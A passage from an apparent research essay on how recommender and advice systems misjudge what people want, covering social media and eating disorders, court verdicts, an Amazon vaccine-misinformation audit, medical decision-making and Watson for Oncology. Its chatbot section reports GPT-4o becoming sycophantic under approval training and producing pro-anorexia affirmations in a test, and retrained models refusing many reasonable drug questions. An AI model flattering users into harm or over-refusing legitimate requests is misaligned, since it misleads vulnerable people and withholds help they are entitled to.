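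Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults with current or past eating disorders. The interviews suggest that participants who used social media to look for content about recovery and mental well-being were drawn into repeated cycles of weight-loss and beauty videos. They also found real support on the same platforms. In a second article, *How social media draws vulnerable users back to eating disorder content*, one of the researchers adds that people followed recovery accounts and blocked upsetting material, but still saw helpful and harmful posts side by side. Some thought this had contributed to setbacks.

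The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, reports in *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* that 58 per cent of the people it surveyed found body-focused or disordered eating content hard to avoid even when they were trying to. The charity surveyed its own community, so the figure is weak evidence about users in general but better evidence about people with eating disorders, whose preferences matter most here.

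Moderators, who decide which posts to remove, face the same problem. EDC (2025), a coalition of eating disorder organisations, told Meta's Oversight Board that automated moderation often removes posts supporting recovery and leaves posts promoting eating disorders. Meta's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts Bundle* describes two such mistakes or near-mistakes. On first review, the company removed one person's description of living with an eating disorder and a photograph from a mental health professional's advice on how to talk about other people's weight.

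Separating the two kinds of post would solve only part of the problem. Greene, Norling and colleagues point out in *Visions of recovery* that recovery communities on TikTok differ and that many hashtags concern a particular disorder. Advice that helps someone with anorexia to eat more freely may not suit someone recovering from binge eating. A before-and-after photograph may encourage one viewer but lead another to compare her weight with the person's in the "before" picture.

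### Whether exposure causes harm

Meta's earlier research relied on teenagers' own accounts of how Instagram affected them. The Wall Street Journal (2021) published some of it, including a finding that 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. A 2019 Meta slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The slide summarised research on girls who already had such issues, so the figure doesn't apply to all teenage girls.

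Facebook added notes to some of the slides, objecting that the results were subjective perceptions and could not support causal claims. The objection is fair, because a girl may know that she felt worse after scrolling but can't know how she would have felt after an hour doing something else. Her answer is still some evidence that scrolling made her feel worse, and it bears directly on whether she wanted what she saw.

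In the proposed mechanism, girls who feel bad linger on certain posts, the recommender shows them more like those, and the extra posts make them feel worse than they otherwise would. Because feeling bad also affects what girls see, comparing different people's feeds can't isolate the harm from the extra posts. To measure it, researchers need to change what people see.

Blackburn and Hogg tested how TikTok videos affect women's body image. According to Theravive, a mental health website, some women watched videos of young women restricting their food and giving dieting and workout tips, while a control group watched seven or eight minutes of videos of nature, cooking and animals. Both groups answered questions about their body image before and after. HealthDay's *TikTok Videos Glamorize Eating Disorders and Harm Women's Body Image* (2024) reports that less than ten minutes of the dieting videos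 reduced women's satisfaction with their bodies.

This is good evidence that such videos can cause harm, at least briefly. The experiment did not test what happens over months, when people might grow more distressed or get used to the videos. The researchers also chose to show the videos in a concentrated form, whereas eating-disorder-adjacent posts made up about a tenth of what even the vulnerable teenagers in Meta's study saw.

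Other experiments last longer but change much more than one kind of post. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to leave the platform for four weeks in 2018. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports larger experiments run before the 2020 US election. Some users left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the control groups left for only the first week.

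Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and reached other American colleges at different times. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses national surveys of students to compare changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Students' choices about whether to join could not have caused these differences, but the method assumes that mental health would otherwise have followed similar trends at both groups of colleges.

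| Study | Change | Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Leaving Facebook for 4 weeks | Well-being | 0.09 SD better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Leaving Facebook for 6 weeks | Happiness, depression and anxiety | 0.06 SD better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Leaving Instagram for 6 weeks | Happiness, depression and anxiety | 0.04 SD better |
| Braghieri and colleagues, 2022 | Facebook arriving at a college | Mental health | 0.085 SD worse |

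All four results suggest small harms. An improvement of 0.04 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population past fewer than 2 in every 100 people. Participants in the experiments also knew whether they had left the platform, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

Braghieri and colleagues think that social comparison explains much of their result, partly because the effect was larger among students who were more likely to compare badly with their peers. That supports the first two steps of the mechanism but not the third, because Facebook had no News Feed until September 2006, after the colleges had gained access. Before then, students mostly visited one another's profiles, so Facebook could apparently make them feel worse without a recommender to rank their friends' posts.

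### Small averages and badly affected minorities

A small average effect can mean that everyone is slightly worse off or that a few people are much worse off. An average fall in well-being of 0.05 standard deviations, close to what the Instagram experiment found, could mean that using Instagram lowered every user's well-being by that amount, or that it lowered the well-being of 5 per cent of users by a full standard deviation and did not affect the rest.

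Even a large experiment might not be able to distinguish the two cases by the spread of people's scores. If the badly affected 5 per cent were otherwise typical, the standard deviation would rise by only about 2 per cent. Researchers therefore look at groups they have reason to think are vulnerable.

In an exploratory analysis, Allcott and colleagues found that women under 25 accounted for most of the benefit of leaving Instagram, and people over 35 for most of the benefit of leaving Facebook. Exploratory results are less reliable, because a team that examines many groups will find differences in some by chance. Even so, the Instagram result is what the body-image hypothesis would predict.

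In *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth With Emotional Distress* (2023), Thai, Davis and colleagues studied 220 people aged 17 to 25 with symptoms of anxiety or depression. They asked half of them to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. Those who cut down came to feel better about their appearance and weight than the control group did. Appearance and weight esteem are closer to self-esteem than what the larger experiments measured, but the participants again knew which group they were in, and the researchers did not control which posts they stopped seeing.

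Averages therefore do not rule out serious harm to a minority, and there is some evidence that young women and distressed people fare worse. It is still unknown how many people are badly affected, or how severely. The figures on what vulnerable users see can't settle this because they measure exposure rather than harm.

### What the trials decided

American courts have considered harm to individual users mostly as a question of design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known as Kaley or KGM. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to The News International's *'Addictive by design'*, she had a diagnosis of body dysmorphia, a condition in which people worry obsessively about their appearance.

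The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million.

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, platforms are not liable for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and the court told jurors not to consider the content she saw, as the Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports. Meta blamed other causes, including a turbulent home life, and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. But she only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor.

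The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube appealed a few days later, ABC News reported. In late October, The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026) listed both appeals but no ruling on either.

A second Los Angeles trial would have dealt more directly with body image, because the plaintiffs, two teenagers known as SJ and KDB, blamed social media for eating disorders as well as depression and anxiety. All four companies they sued settled. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap was the last to settle, in early November, before opening statements. No jury decided whether the platforms had caused the eating disorders. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media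 trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling limits legal costs and spares executives from testifying, so the settlements are weak evidence about the claims either way.

The largest settlement, worth up to $18 billion, resolved nearly all the US states' cases against Meta in August. The company agreed to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. But in November a California appeals court declined to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims, according to *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (Curley, 2026).

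In the March verdict, a jury that had heard weeks of testimony concluded that careless design had contributed to one woman's illness. The verdict isn't evidence that a preference model misjudged her, because jurors had to ignore which posts the recommender chose. An endless feed could keep someone up until three in the morning even if it ranked every post exactly as they would on reflection. In the two-self model, autoplay and endless scrolling make a session harder to leave, whatever it contains.

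Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that when Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, it claimed that Kaley was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. If that is true, the content of the feed mattered a great deal, and so did the recommender that selected it. The argument may help Meta in court, but it doesn't settle whether the recommender should have selected different content.

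### Whether a wrong estimate did the damage

The first step of the four-step test is to establish that the model was wrong about what someone wanted. This is easiest for people in recovery, who followed recovery accounts and blocked upsetting posts but still received weight-loss videos. Both what they did and what they said showed that they didn't want these videos. The step is uncertain for the teenagers in Meta's study, because Meta asked how they felt, not what they wanted to see.

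Anorexia makes the question even harder because people with the illness often don't regard their dieting as a problem. Someone with anorexia might think carefully and still ask for videos that encourage it. If reflective preference means what they want after careful thought, a recommender that shows them these videos has estimated their wishes correctly. If it means what they would want once they were well enough to weigh the facts, the recommender is wrong, but then somebody has to judge how far the illness is distorting their wishes. Doctors make such judgements after examining a patient, but a platform would have to make them about strangers from viewing records.

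The evidence for the second step, that errors change the feed, is suggestive. Vulnerable people's feeds do differ from other people's, and Meta's existing filters would rarely have offset the error. The filters missed 98.5 per cent of the "sensitive" content that Meta thought might be unsuitable for teenagers, because the company had built them to catch posts that break its rules. The evidence lacks a comparison of ranked and unranked feeds like the one in the Twitter audit.

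The third step has the best support. Short exposure to dieting videos worsens body image, and leaving social media improves mood slightly on average. But no experiment has removed only the posts that border on eating disorder content from vulnerable people's usual feeds and then followed those people for months.

A recommender with an accurate model of what its users want would probably do less harm to people in recovery, since it would stop sending weight-loss videos to someone who had blocked them. It might not help a student who feels plainer and lonelier each time she looks at her friends' holiday photographs, but who wants to see them and would still want to after a month's reflection.

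## Unsafe medical recommendations

Whether a treatment suits a patient depends on the probability of each possible outcome, which medical research can estimate, and on how much the patient minds each one. A system that misjudges either can recommend the wrong treatment, and the bad advice may look the same in both cases.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an operation has an 80 per cent chance of relieving a man's urinary symptoms and a 10 per cent chance of ending his sex life. Relief is worth 10 points to him, and losing his sex life is worth −100. The expected value of the operation is 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −2, so he is better off without the operation. Either of the two mistakes in the table would reverse this advice.

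| Mistake | Chance of losing his sex life | Cost to him | Expected value | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100 | −2 | Don't operate |
| Misjudging what he wants | 10% | 20 | +6 | Operate |
| Misjudging the medical facts | 1% | 100 | +7 | Operate |

Talking longer with the man could correct the figure of 20, but correcting the 1 per cent would require better medical data. Only an error in the first figure, which represents what he wants, makes the preference model inaccurate.

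The distinction is less clear when the man himself has the facts wrong. If he believes that the operation never affects anyone's sex life, he will ask for it, and a system that grants his request has misjudged his reflective preference.

### Vaccine misinformation on Amazon

Online shops rank health products much as they rank anything else, usually without considering whether a product's claims are true. Juneja and Mitra (2021) measured the resulting vaccine misinformation on Amazon in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*. They wrote the paper while scientists were still working on coronavirus vaccines, and Amazon may have changed its systems since.

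Researchers ran 48 searches on Amazon, covering ten topics such as "MMR vaccine and autism", for 15 days in a row without logging in. They sorted the results in each of the five ways Amazon offered. Of the 36,000 results, 10.47 per cent promoted health misinformation and 8.99 per cent debunked it. The products included books, clothing and dietary supplements. Amazon's default order, "featured", returned a lot of misinformation, while sorting by newest arrivals returned more debunking.

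Misinformation also tended to rank above debunking, especially when the team sorted by lowest price or average customer review. Sorting by price doesn't involve estimating what users want, so a wrong estimate can't explain that order. Sorting by review does use stated preferences, but only those of people who chose to buy the product. Someone who buys an anti-vaccine book may sincerely give it five stars, but that rating is a poor guide for a parent who typed the same search to find out whether a rumour was true.

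The second half of the audit tested personalisation. Automated accounts spent seven days building a history by searching, clicking on products, adding them to the cart, marking favourable reviews as helpful or following a contributor. Accounts that did this with misinformation products were recommended more misinformation than accounts that did it with neutral or debunking products. Clicking on a misinformation product led to more misinformation on the homepage than adding it to the cart did. Juneja and Mitra conclude that Amazon promotes products most heavily when someone has shown interest but no intention of buying. If so, the system was responding most strongly to the weaker evidence of what users want, because people click on alarming titles out of curiosity as well as agreement.

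Advertising could explain some of the other recommendations, because those collected from product pages and from the page that appears after adding something to the cart included sponsored products. The homepage lists had no sponsored category, so the effect of clicking is harder to explain by advertising.

Video platforms can respond to viewing in a similar way. Juneja and Mitra describe an earlier YouTube audit that found that watching videos on topics like vaccine controversies affected how much misinformation appeared in later search results and recommendations. The audits that Hilbert and colleagues pooled also covered video platforms, but they mixed health with other topics.

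The Amazon audit shows that a click could change the system's recommendations. Like other audits that use fake profiles, it can't show that the system was wrong about what people wanted. A more accurate preference model would probably stop recommending an anti-vaccine book to a worried parent, but it might keep recommending it to a committed opponent of vaccines. The audit also did not measure whether anyone refused a vaccine. The researchers used automated accounts partly to avoid filling real people's recommendations with misinformation.

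Juneja and Mitra want Amazon to treat vaccine searches as especially important and hold the results to a higher standard. That standard would protect both the parent and the opponent, because it relies on what is true about vaccines and not on what either of them wants.

### Doctors who misjudge their patients

Doctors also have to estimate what people want before recommending something, and they often do it badly. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients' Preferences Matter*, a report for the King's Fund, a charity that works on English health policy, call this a preference misdiagnosis. They define a preference diagnosis as a doctor's inference of what a patient would choose if fully informed, which is close to what reflective preference means here. In their notation, the right treatment T is a function of two diagnoses:

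T = f(D_M, D_P)

D_M is the medical diagnosis and D_P is the preference diagnosis. Medical training concentrates on the medical one.

In one example, Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure and breast cancer, has a successful mastectomy at her surgeon's insistence. She then meets a friend of the same age who chose hormone therapy to slow her own cancer because something else would probably kill her first. Susan realises that she would have chosen the same. The hospital would have launched an inquiry if she had turned out not to have cancer, but nobody investigates because the pathologist confirmed that she did.

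The report also cites a 2010 study of breast cancer by Lee and colleagues. Doctors believed that 71 per cent of patients considered keeping their breast a top priority, but only 7 per cent of patients said so. Among patients considering chemotherapy, doctors believed that 96 per cent would rate living as long as possible a top priority, and 59 per cent did. A doctor who attributed these priorities to individual patients at the rates doctors believed would be wrong about at least 64 in every 100 on keeping their breast and 37 in every 100 on living as long as possible.

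A woman who doesn't consider keeping her breast a top priority may still choose the smaller operation because she will recover sooner, so it doesn't follow that 64 in 100 women had the wrong operation. To show that misjudged preferences change treatment, we need to see what happens when people's preferences are better informed.

*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), the same team's article in the BMJ, cites randomised trials that come close to this. In Britain, women with abnormal menstrual bleeding received a decision aid, which sets out the options and their risks, and an interview to clarify what they wanted. Of these women, 38 per cent had surgery, compared with 48 per cent of those without this help. In Toronto, a decision aid for people with stable angina, a form of chest pain, reduced the share who preferred surgery from 75 to 58 per cent. Two of the three authors had professional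 ties to organisations that make decision aids, but the trial results don't depend on the authors' opinion of the aids.

Patients can also be badly wrong about the facts. In one American study that the article cites, nearly 90 per cent of patients having a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries believed it would reduce their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it would not. The Los Angeles Times' *17% of women with early-stage breast cancer have unnecessary mastectomies* (2016) reports a survey of 2,402 women, many of whom had a healthy breast removed for no medical reason because of misconceptions about surgery. A surgeon who followed these women's stated preferences would still have made a preference misdiagnosis.

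Past treatment decisions are risky data for a recommender to learn from. In 2010, English health authorities provided an artery procedure for stable angina at rates ranging from just over 10 to just under 100 per 100,000 people. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* attributes such differences to uncertainty about what patients want and what treatments do, and says that doctors facing either kind of uncertainty tend to be swayed by what is available locally. A recommender trained on these decisions could wrongly infer that patients in an area prefer the procedure, when they receive it more often because local hospitals are better equipped to provide it.

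Susan's case meets all four parts of the test for harm, but it seems to be an illustration written to meet them. The evidence from real patients is less complete. Doctors misjudge what patients care about, and informing patients leads some of them to avoid surgery. But the trials improved patients' knowledge and did not test whether treatment changes when only the doctor's estimate of what patients care about improves. Treatment probably would change, since many patients ask their doctor what to do and accept the answer.

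### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

Mulley and colleagues advise doctors to use data about similar patients to estimate what a patient wants, then refine the estimate by talking to the patient. An unconscious patient can't have that conversation. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains that most people leave no written instructions, and that the instructions people do leave often don't cover the situation that arises. Relatives usually have to decide, and many legal systems and ethicists ask them to choose what the patient would have chosen. The review *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* reports that friends, estranged relatives and court-appointed representatives often do no better than chance at this.

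In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health and values, and ask what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations. When a patient could no longer speak, the predictor would compare her with the people surveyed and estimate the probability that she would accept each treatment.

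Critics object that predicting a patient's treatment preferences from demographic data treats her as a member of a group. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the worry that such predictions threaten her autonomy, because decisions about her care should reflect her own values rather than correlations with race, age or income. For example, suppose 80 per cent of devout women over 70 in a survey would accept a feeding tube. A devout woman of 75 who had watched her sister live with one for years might still firmly refuse it.

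In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a version that would learn from the individual. It would use a language model trained further on material that the patient had produced or that described her. The data might then include the sister's illness.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say that their own prototype is unfinished but report an early result from another team. Starke and colleagues used a somewhat different method to build a similar predictor of patient preferences, and it was right up to 70.6 per cent of the time. That is at least as accurate as human representatives are typically estimated to be. Two of the people involved, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the proposal as too optimistic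 about language models.

How impressive an accuracy of about 70 per cent is depends on how much patients agree with one another. If 70 per cent of patients would refuse a certain treatment, a program that predicted refusal for everybody would be just as accurate without any information about them. Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, although their consequences can be very different. Doctors can often stop a treatment that turns out to be unwanted, but they cannot reverse a decision to withhold one after the patient has died. On the other hand, people are not perfectly consistent themselves. Earp and colleagues mention a language model that predicted people's answers to non-medical questions about 85 per cent as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

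The bigger difficulty is finding out whether a prediction was correct. The patient may have left no record of her wishes, and she can't confirm the prediction while incapacitated. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. Researchers therefore test predictors on healthy or competent people, who say what they would want in imagined situations. Mulley and colleagues doubt the value of such hypothetical preferences and want data from people who are ill. If they are right, a predictor could score well in these tests and still be wrong about patients.

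Earp and colleagues reply that relatives face the same uncertainty, so the predictor should be compared with relatives tested in the same way. This is a good argument for using a predictor as a second opinion, but a weaker one for following its advice, since both methods can make the same error if they rely on what the patient said when she was well. One suggestion avoids part of the problem by having the model draft a person's advance instructions while she can still read and correct them, so that doctors can later work from answers she approved.

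None of this evidence shows that a predictor caused harm. A wrong prediction would be an unusually clear case of an inaccurate preference model, and following it could give a patient months of treatment she would have refused. But relatives also make wrong predictions, so a predictor would add to the harm only if its errors were more frequent or worse than theirs.

### Chat assistants trained on approval

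People who can speak for themselves increasingly ask chatbots for advice, and chatbot developers have the opposite problem of too much feedback. Users and paid raters constantly judge the chatbot's answers. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which is a preference model for answers and often uses the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

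Users rate an answer within seconds, but bad medical advice may take months to do any damage. Suppose a woman writes that she has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets because she feels fine. One answer congratulates her on listening to her body. The other explains that high blood pressure often has no symptoms and urges her to call her doctor. The company scores answers by combining a main signal, which includes accuracy and safety, with a prediction of whether users will click thumbs-up. The numbers below are made up.

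| Answer | Main signal | Predicted approval | Total if approval counts for 50% | Total if approval counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congratulates her | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Urges her to call her doctor | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Giving approval more weight ranks the dangerous answer first, just as giving replies more weight put the angry post first. She may be more likely to approve of the congratulations, but it is a mistake to treat her approval as what she would want if she knew the risk.

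OpenAI believes that something similar happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

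OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released it. The A/B test relied largely on the same kind of evidence as the new training signal, so a sycophantic update was likely to pass it.

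*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Because this was a test, it shows that ChatGPT would produce dangerous text, but not that anyone was injured.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all. That may explain why many users found the flattery irritating. It doesn't explain the answers about hunger, because someone with an eating disorder might like those very much. A personality fitted to that person's ratings could be worse for them than the default.

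It is less certain that people reward flattery in general. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to questions in which the user expressed an opinion, making the answers agree more effusively. Human judges preferred the effusive version only about half the time. Four reward models trained on human comparisons favoured it at a similar rate, though their choices on particular answers often differed from people's. Three general-purpose language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with such models could therefore introduce a bias towards flattery that the raters did not have.

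However, these judges were reading flattery addressed to somebody else, which most people find easier to resist. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings came from the users the model was flattering. This difference might explain why OpenAI saw ratings favour agreeable answers while the human judges in the experiment were indifferent.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested the tendency by asking five language models for false information about drugs that have both a generic name and a brand name. For example, a model might be asked to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. A person who believed the answer might take both and get a double dose. In earlier tests, all five models had matched the generic and brand names almost perfectly, so they had the information needed to detect the mistake.

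The team tested 50 pairs of drug names. In one version they gave the model only the request, and in another they also told it that it could refuse and prompted it to recall the facts about the drugs first.

| Model | Did not comply with the bare request | Refused when given permission and a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |
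| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 66%, without the correct reason |

The large improvement from a few extra words suggests that the models had the medical knowledge but misjudged what the user wanted. They treated the request as an instruction to write an argument, whereas a confused patient would want to hear that the two drugs are the same. Users can't be expected to add the reminder themselves, because a user who already knew the drugs were the same would not need to ask.

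Chen and colleagues also trained two of the models further on 300 examples of refusing illogical requests. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were absent from the training examples, refusals rose from 12 to 100 per cent for GPT-4o mini and from 30 to 99 per cent for Llama 3 8B. General test scores hardly changed. But the retrained models also refused some reasonable requests. GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20, and Llama 3 8B with 12 of 20. The team considers this balance acceptable, partly because the models explained their refusals. But refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests is a lot if people are asking about their own medicines.

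All five models are now old, so these rates should not be applied to current assistants. In the test, the larger models generally used the hints better than the smaller ones. Chen and colleagues are hopeful about models that reason before answering, but did not test any. Newer models may therefore do better, but a fair comparison would need to give them the same requests without hints, since the largest older models did well only with help.

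Approval-trained assistants meet most of the four-step test. They misjudge what a misinformed user would want on reflection, and this changes what they write. The retraining results show that the same models could have given a safer answer if their developers had trained them toward a better goal. These sources don't establish a link to injury. The drug experiment examined only the models' answers, and OpenAI's account discusses risks to mental health but doesn't describe anyone who was harmed.

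### Watson for Oncology

The systems in the drug-name experiment had the facts and gave bad advice anyway. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments to doctors, is harder to classify. IBM sold it to hospitals on several continents and promoted it as able to learn from enormous amounts of medical data. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, found that Watson's recommendations came entirely from training by a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center.

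STAT's reporters watched a training session on bladder cancer in which three specialists met with IBM's engineers and decided which treatments Watson should mark green (recommended), orange (worth considering) or red (not recommended). One question concerned patients whose cancer had persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The doctors could recommend surgery to remove the bladder, which in the surgeon's experience did not improve survival, or more chemotherapy combined with radiation. They had to choose a colour even though there was little evidence either way.

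Later sessions added real cases from the hospital, but only to reinforce the doctors' choices. Watson was not trained on whether the patients had lived longer. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result a "very unapologetic bias" and defended the method, saying the hospital's experience was the next best thing to a randomised trial. The judgement of such specialists could improve care at a small hospital that rarely sees a certain cancer.

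A year later STAT obtained internal IBM presentations. Its *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports that one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using invented patients. IBM used 635 training cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, numbers it had chosen without advice from statisticians. Some recommendations departed from national guidelines. The presentations mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

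In the example that received the most attention, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label warns that the drug can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to people who are bleeding seriously.

Watson learned a few specialists' preferences, which explains some of the complaints about it. Doctors abroad said it favoured American patients and methods. In an unpublished study at a Danish hospital, its recommendations matched those of the hospital's doctors only about 33 per cent of the time, and the hospital decided not to buy it. Elsewhere, agreement reached 96 per cent for some cancers.

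Studies of a single disease also disagree. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91 per cent agreement among 250 patients at a Shanghai hospital, while *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* found 66.9 per cent among 175. The lower figure includes both cases in which Watson recommended the hospital's choice (44 per cent of all cases) and cases in which it only considered that choice acceptable. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) counts agreement the same way.

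In the smaller study, agreement was 87.5 per cent for the earliest-stage cancers and 47.1 per cent for the most advanced, perhaps because doctors' preferences matter most where evidence is thin. The Shanghai results don't show the same pattern, with 88 per cent agreement for the most advanced cancers. Agreement only shows that two groups of doctors make similar choices. Both groups could be wrong, and their choices may not be what the patient wants.

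The recommendation of bevacizumab for the bleeding patient needs another explanation, because a lung specialist would be unlikely to choose that drug for him. Too few of the invented cases may have combined lung cancer with severe bleeding for Watson to learn not to recommend the drug to such patients. Or its method of combining facts about a patient may have let points in favour of the drug outweigh the bleeding, which should have ruled it out. IBM mostly blamed the training in its presentations, but STAT's report does not establish which fault produced this recommendation.

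Watson therefore seems to have suffered from both problems, and each made the other worse. With plentiful data on how patients fared, IBM could have discovered where the specialists' habits were mistaken. More examples of what the same specialists would do would only have helped Watson imitate them more closely. Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred invented cases because old records don't reflect the newest treatments. That was a fair concern, since one of its doctors told STAT that the guidelines for a whole group of lung cancer patients had recently changed within a week. But invented patients have no outcomes, so IBM couldn't use them to find the specialists' mistakes.

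Watson also learned doctors' preferences rather than patients'. Informed patients differ on whether an uncertain benefit is worth losing their bladder, and the reporters noted that uncertainty about patients' preferences clouded some training decisions. A single colour for everyone in the same clinical situation can't express those differences. A 50-year-old who would accept any operation for a small chance of cure and an 80-year-old who wants to stay out of hospital need different advice even if their scans are identical. In the terms of Mulley and colleagues, Watson attempted a medical diagnosis but used doctors' preferences in place of a diagnosis of what the patient wanted.

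Knowing more about the bleeding man's wishes would not have helped, because the drug was dangerous whatever he wanted. His case therefore fails the four-step test for harm from an inaccurate preference model. A patient like Susan, for whom Watson recommended aggressive treatment because New York specialists favoured it, would be a much better example, but the reports don't describe such a patient.

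STAT reported that the internal slides made no mention of harmed patients. Fortune (2018) restated this as a claim that no patients were harmed, which slides about a product's performance can't support. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the bevacizumab recommendation came from a test of the system and that no real patient had received it.

Watson advised doctors, who could reject its recommendations, and some did. A doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that they could not use it for most cases. Scientific American reports that hospitals with fewer specialists relied more heavily on Watson's recommendations, so the doctors' ability to reject bad advice would have protected patients least where Watson was supposed to be most useful.

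## Whether a more expressive model does less harm

Watson's single colour for everyone in the same clinical situation could not represent patients' different preferences. An obvious remedy is a more expressive preference model. The argument that this would reduce harm has four premises:

1. The harm comes from preferences that the current model cannot represent.
2. A more expressive model can represent them.
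3. The available data are enough to learn them.
4. The recommender then uses what it has learned in the user's interest.

### Which harms come from a narrow model

Some harms occur because the model is too simple to represent what different users want. For example, a single score for the flashing video could not suit both the people who enjoyed it and those who got migraines. A designer can usually make the model more expressive, but ordinary training may still fail to find the preferences that the new model can represent, as Guo and colleagues found with longer vectors.

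The girl who lingers on dieting videos is a different case. Even a simple model could give those videos a low score, but it gives them a high one because its designers assumed that people linger on what they like. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that this assumption distorts recommenders in general, because clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions.

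To help her, designers would also have to widen the model of behaviour to allow for habit, impulse and short-sightedness. Researchers in robotics and AI study how to work out what someone wants from what they do, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning.

### The cost of assuming that people choose well

Most of these methods assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning they choose better options more often and make only random mistakes. The usual formula extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options.

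Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much damage this assumption does. They used simulated people, because nobody has an independent record of what real people want. Each simulated person had a bias, such as short-sightedness, optimism or overestimating their control over events. A program estimated each person's preferences from their actions.

When the program wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. This loss of accuracy was much greater than the differences in accuracy between biases when the program modelled each one correctly. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the few steps they plan ahead. The program infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one. A recommender makes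 the same mistake if a man watches another street-fight clip instead of going to bed and it infers that he values the clip more than the sleep.

A bias could even make preferences easier to infer, if the program modelled it correctly. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged into traffic in much the same way however much they cared about speed, but short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake. Watching the most short-sighted driver removed about half of the program's uncertainty about which of four possible sets of preferences was right, while watching the most far-sighted driver removed almost none.

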